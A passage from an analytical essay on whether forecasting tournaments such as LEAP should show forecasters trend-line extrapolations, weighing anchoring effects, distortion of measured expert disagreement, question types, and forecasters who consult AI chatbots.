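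| Line after a first answer | Keeps independent answers and measures w | Careless first answers | A line and a second screen | The first answers survive |
| Line on request | Leaves the choice to forecasters | Few people ask | The same as a default line | Only those who opened it are affected |
| Line added only to the aggregate | Forecasters stay independent | Somebody has to choose its weight | The same as a default line | Organisers can remove it and recalculate |

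The last five rules need much of the same work, whether or not anyone sees the trend line. Somebody has to find a series that matches the resolution rule, check it and fit a curve. Benjamin and colleagues report that the combination of models they eventually preferred came from a pool of 28, and that the simple models also needed fewer resources to run and were less likely to break.

The display rules differ in how easily organisers can undo a mistake. Correcting a trend line while a question is open is awkward because early forecasters will have seen a different line from later ones. Metaculus warns that clarifying an open question can cause a similar problem and harm some forecasters' scores. By default, it also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it. Organisers could likewise hide a trend line after a set period until someone has checked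 it against new data.

They could also try to filter out bad trend lines before anyone sees them. Late in SAGE's season, the team built a method for spotting model forecasts that were clearly worse than spreading the probability evenly over the answers. Given one of these bad forecasts and one other forecast, it identified the bad one 69% of the time, which Benjamin and colleagues think may have been enough for a filter. But the method needed months of resolved questions, which a new AI panel wouldn't have.

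Showing several trend lines is most honest when the data support several, though SAGE's volunteers gave more weight to a model that agreed with them. If the display includes a steep line and a shallow one, optimists and sceptics could each find support for their view. Track records would help people choose between the lines, but only if the forecasts were made before the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses an AI system whose record on ForecastBench came from two rounds of questions that had already resolved. About 1.65% of the system's search results had leakage problems, meaning that they could contain information from after the forecast date, and even one such article can give away an answer.

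Organisers who hide a trend extrapolation from forecasters can publish it alongside the aggregate forecast instead of blending it in. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists expert, community and AI forecasts of political events separately, so readers can see where the forecasts differ.

### One question under two rules

LEAP's question about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench shows how much the timing of a display matters. Bastani and colleagues had already published a trend extrapolation that reached parity in November 2026 when the panel's groups gave median years from 2028 to 2033.

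Suppose the survey had shown everyone that line, and that nobody had already used it. If each year means 1 July, these are the medians that the panel would have given at two weights, the 0.14 estimated for SAGE's volunteers and the roughly 0.4 found in several advice experiments:

| Group | Without the line | w = 0.14 | w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | July 2028 | April 2028 | November 2027 |
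| Experts | July 2030 | December 2029 | January 2029 |
| Public | July 2033 | July 2032 | November 2030 |

If the experts saw the trend line from the start, the institute might publish January 2029 as their view, even though they would have said 2030 without it. If they saw the line only after giving a first answer, the institute would have both dates.

Suppose the line was badly wrong and put parity in July 2035. Showing it by default would move the experts' forecast to March 2031 at the lower weight and July 2032 at the higher one. Even if someone found the mistake a month later, the institute would have no answers unaffected by the line. Under the other rule, it could publish the first answers.

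Asking twice takes more of forecasters' time, and if prizes depend only on the final answer, forecasters have no reason to think about the first one. Organisers could fix this by scoring both answers, or by choosing one at random to score after the question resolves. Some forecasters may also defend their first answer because they have committed to it, so the trend line would influence them less than if they had seen it on the opening screen.

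### Better forecasts or a record of what experts think

The trend line in this example also narrows the gap between experts and the public, from 36 months to 31 at the lower weight and 22 at the higher one. That is acceptable in a tournament run only to produce the most accurate forecast, because its users care whether the aggregate is right and care little whether the organisers influenced it.

By contrast, Murphy and colleagues designed LEAP to record what experts believe, how much they disagree and how their views change. One of its main findings is that experts expect faster AI progress than the public does. If everyone saw the same trend line, their forecasts would partly reflect that line rather than their own views.

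Showing forecasters the same trend line could greatly reduce measured disagreement. Across LEAP's questions, differences between experts account for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other 49%. If everyone gave the shared line a weight of 0.4 and their own uncertainty stayed the same, the share due to differences between experts would fall to about 27%. With a weight of 0.14, it would fall to about 43%. A reader could easily take such a drop as a sign that experts were coming to agree about AI.

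Changing what forecasters see can distort comparisons over time just as easily. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to repeat its recurring questions once a year, and in spring 2026 it reported that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months. If it had added a steep trend extrapolation to the survey page during those months, nobody could tell how much of the rise came from the extrapolation.

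Keeping the same format every year reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the line moves as new data arrive. If the line rises from 40% to 60% and w is 0.14, the panel's forecast rises by 2.8 points even if nobody's own view has changed. Part of that rise is justified, since well-informed experts would have noticed some of the same data anyway.

Some of LEAP's questions pose a further difficulty because the panel helps decide the outcome. Where no outside data exist, panelists will estimate the true value on the resolution date, and the institute will use their estimates to settle the question. A trend line still on display then could influence both the forecast and the result. The institute also plans to explore scoring rules that compare people's forecasts with one another when there is no outside result. If a rule rewarded guessing what other panelists will say, everyone would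 have a reason to move towards the displayed number, whether or not it was accurate, because they'd know everyone else had seen it.

A defender of default lines can reply that no question is neutral, and there is good evidence for this. In AI Digest's survey, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the revenue of three AI companies would reach about $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. She reviews her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and thinks she must have multiplied the survey's baseline of about $4.5 billion by whatever growth seemed right. The same growth from $6.4 billion, which is probably closer to the true baseline, gives about $24 billion, so the survey's baseline may account for more than half of her error.

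LEAP also uses its baselines to adjust submitted forecasts. If someone forecasts a FrontierMath record below the 19% baseline, the institute raises the forecast to 19%, because a record can't fall.

Removing the baselines would make matters worse, because differences between experts would then partly reflect who happened to know the current score. So LEAP can't avoid influencing its panel. Adding a trend line could still do harm, because it gives forecasters an answer to the question, while a baseline gives them a fact about the present that they all need to answer the same question. I think this difference is large enough that a panel measuring beliefs should show baselines, keep their format fixed, and withhold any trend line until people have answered.

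Showing the line to a random half of the panel would also preserve some answers that the line hasn't influenced, but LEAP's expert panel is too small to measure a modest effect well. On work hours, the middle half of the experts' forecasts for 2030 ran from 9 to 30%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 16 points. A line 20 points above the panel, with a w of 0.14, would move the average by 2.8 points. With 170 experts in each half, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, so the institute could easily miss the effect. With 700 members of the public in each half, the standard error would be about 0.9 points if their forecasts varied as much. That would test the display much better, although the public may use a line differently from experts.

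### Choosing by type of question

A tournament can use different rules for different questions. A trend line is most justified when a quantity has grown for years without a natural limit, as METR's time horizons and the computing power of AI chips have. People tend to flatten growth when they extend it by eye, and forecasts of these quantities depend mostly on calculating repeated doublings. But METR's series is consistent with more than one growth rate, so an organiser should show at least two lines. An accuracy tournament could show them by default.

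Benchmarks scored out of 100 are harder to extrapolate because they have fewer results and a ceiling. A forecaster can instead extrapolate a broader measure and convert the result into a benchmark score. For her end-of-2026 forecast on FrontierMath, Cotra used an Epoch AI index that combines 37 benchmarks. The best model stood at 154 on the index, and scores had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She forecast 169, which corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, then lowered the FrontierMath figure to perhaps 80% because progress usually slows near the top of a benchmark.

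The FrontierMath record had reached 94% by September, so the translated trend was too low and her adjustment increased the error. Both forecasts were still much closer than LEAP's median of 75% for the start of 2031, but Cotra had several more months of results. An index like this gives organisers a longer series than any single test does. But the translation adds another fitted curve, and it is least reliable near the ceiling, where a small change in the benchmark score can correspond to a large change in the index. A single line is easiest to defend while scores are low. When scores are higher, several curves would show forecasters how much the extrapolation depends on the ceiling.

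For questions about AI adoption and revenue, organisers should establish the current value before fitting a trend. Estimates of the share of work hours that AI assists depend heavily on how a survey measures it, and companies' revenue figures come from scattered reports. If organisers can't establish the current value, they should show the range of published values without a trend line.

Trend extrapolations help least on political questions. Nardo argued in December 2026 that the log-linear graphs behind good forecasts of AI capabilities are little use for politics, geopolitics and culture, which will increasingly shape what happens. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024, but it also predicted a great surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. AI 2027 predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026,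 but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo lists questions that forecasters cannot answer with these graphs, such as how the public would respond to warning shots, or whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI.

Nardo's conclusion seems right to me, but the examples don't show that graphs explain why some forecasts succeeded and others failed. Kokotajlo also foresaw chatbots and AI agents, which nobody could have predicted by extending a line, and his political misses weren't failed extrapolations. Organisers would do better to ask whether a series measures the outcome. Opinion polls do for some political questions, and the sensible extrapolation is often a flat line. Cotra expected optimism about AI to exceed pessimism by 4 points at the end of 2026, because a recent poll had put the difference at 4.4 and she saw little reason for it to change.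 A flat line adds almost nothing to a chart of past polls, so showing the chart alone is enough.

One-off events have no data series to extrapolate, and the substitutes can mislead. When LEAP asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematicians had solved one of the seven in the 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them. That rate, about 4% a year, implies a 46% chance of another solution within 15 years. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. An AI solution arrived in September 2026, little more than a year after the survey. The historical rate came from people working without much help from AI, so it is better stated in the background text than drawn as a line, which would have made it look like a forecast about AI. Metaculus considers forecasting especially valuable where a lack of data makes explicit models difficult,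 and on these questions organisers have most to gain from letting forecasters make their own judgments.

### Forecasters who bring their own line

Hiding the trend line no longer ensures that forecasters answer without one, because an AI system can produce a forecast in minutes. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. It gave a forecast of 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes at a cost of $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%.

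All three may be about right, or they may agree because they make the same mistakes. Forecasting systems are usually built on a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude, so two products can share a model, and even those built on different models can read the same articles. We can't tell from one question which explanation is correct, and this one won't resolve until 2040. If many forecasters consult a few models, their errors will stop cancelling even on a platform that displays nothing. The organisers would also be worse off than if the platform showed an official line, because they wouldn't know which numbers people had seen.

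Platforms have begun to make rules about forecasters' use of AI. Metaculus allows people to use AI tools in its competitions as long as their final forecasts "reflect their own decisions and understanding", and it normally bars bots from winning prizes. For a 2025 policy contest with the research organisation RAND, it prohibited bots and automation, which seems to leave open whether asking a chatbot for a trend would count. Neither rule is easy to enforce, because organisers can't tell from a forecast of 7% whether a person or a machine worked it out. It is much easier to hide people's forecasts from bots, as the organisers did with the professionals' answers in the contest described in Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*.

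No known survey measures what share of tournament forecasters ask an AI system for a number, but a hypothetical case shows why that share matters. Suppose an organiser hides the extrapolation, but 60% of forecasters get the same figure from a chatbot and give it a weight of 0.4. The panel's average weight is then 0.24, well above the 0.14 that SAGE's volunteers gave to a model shown on their screens. If the organiser then displayed the extrapolation and only the other 40% responded, giving it a weight of 0.14, the average would rise by just 0.06.

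A default trend line can also influence the chatbots that forecasters consult. A forecaster who pastes the whole question page into a chatbot includes the line, and GPT-4.5's answers on ForecastBench stayed very close to the market prices in its prompt. The chatbot might then repeat the organisers' number, and the forecaster would mistake it for a second opinion. LEAP could add one box to its form asking panelists which AI tools they used and what number each tool gave.
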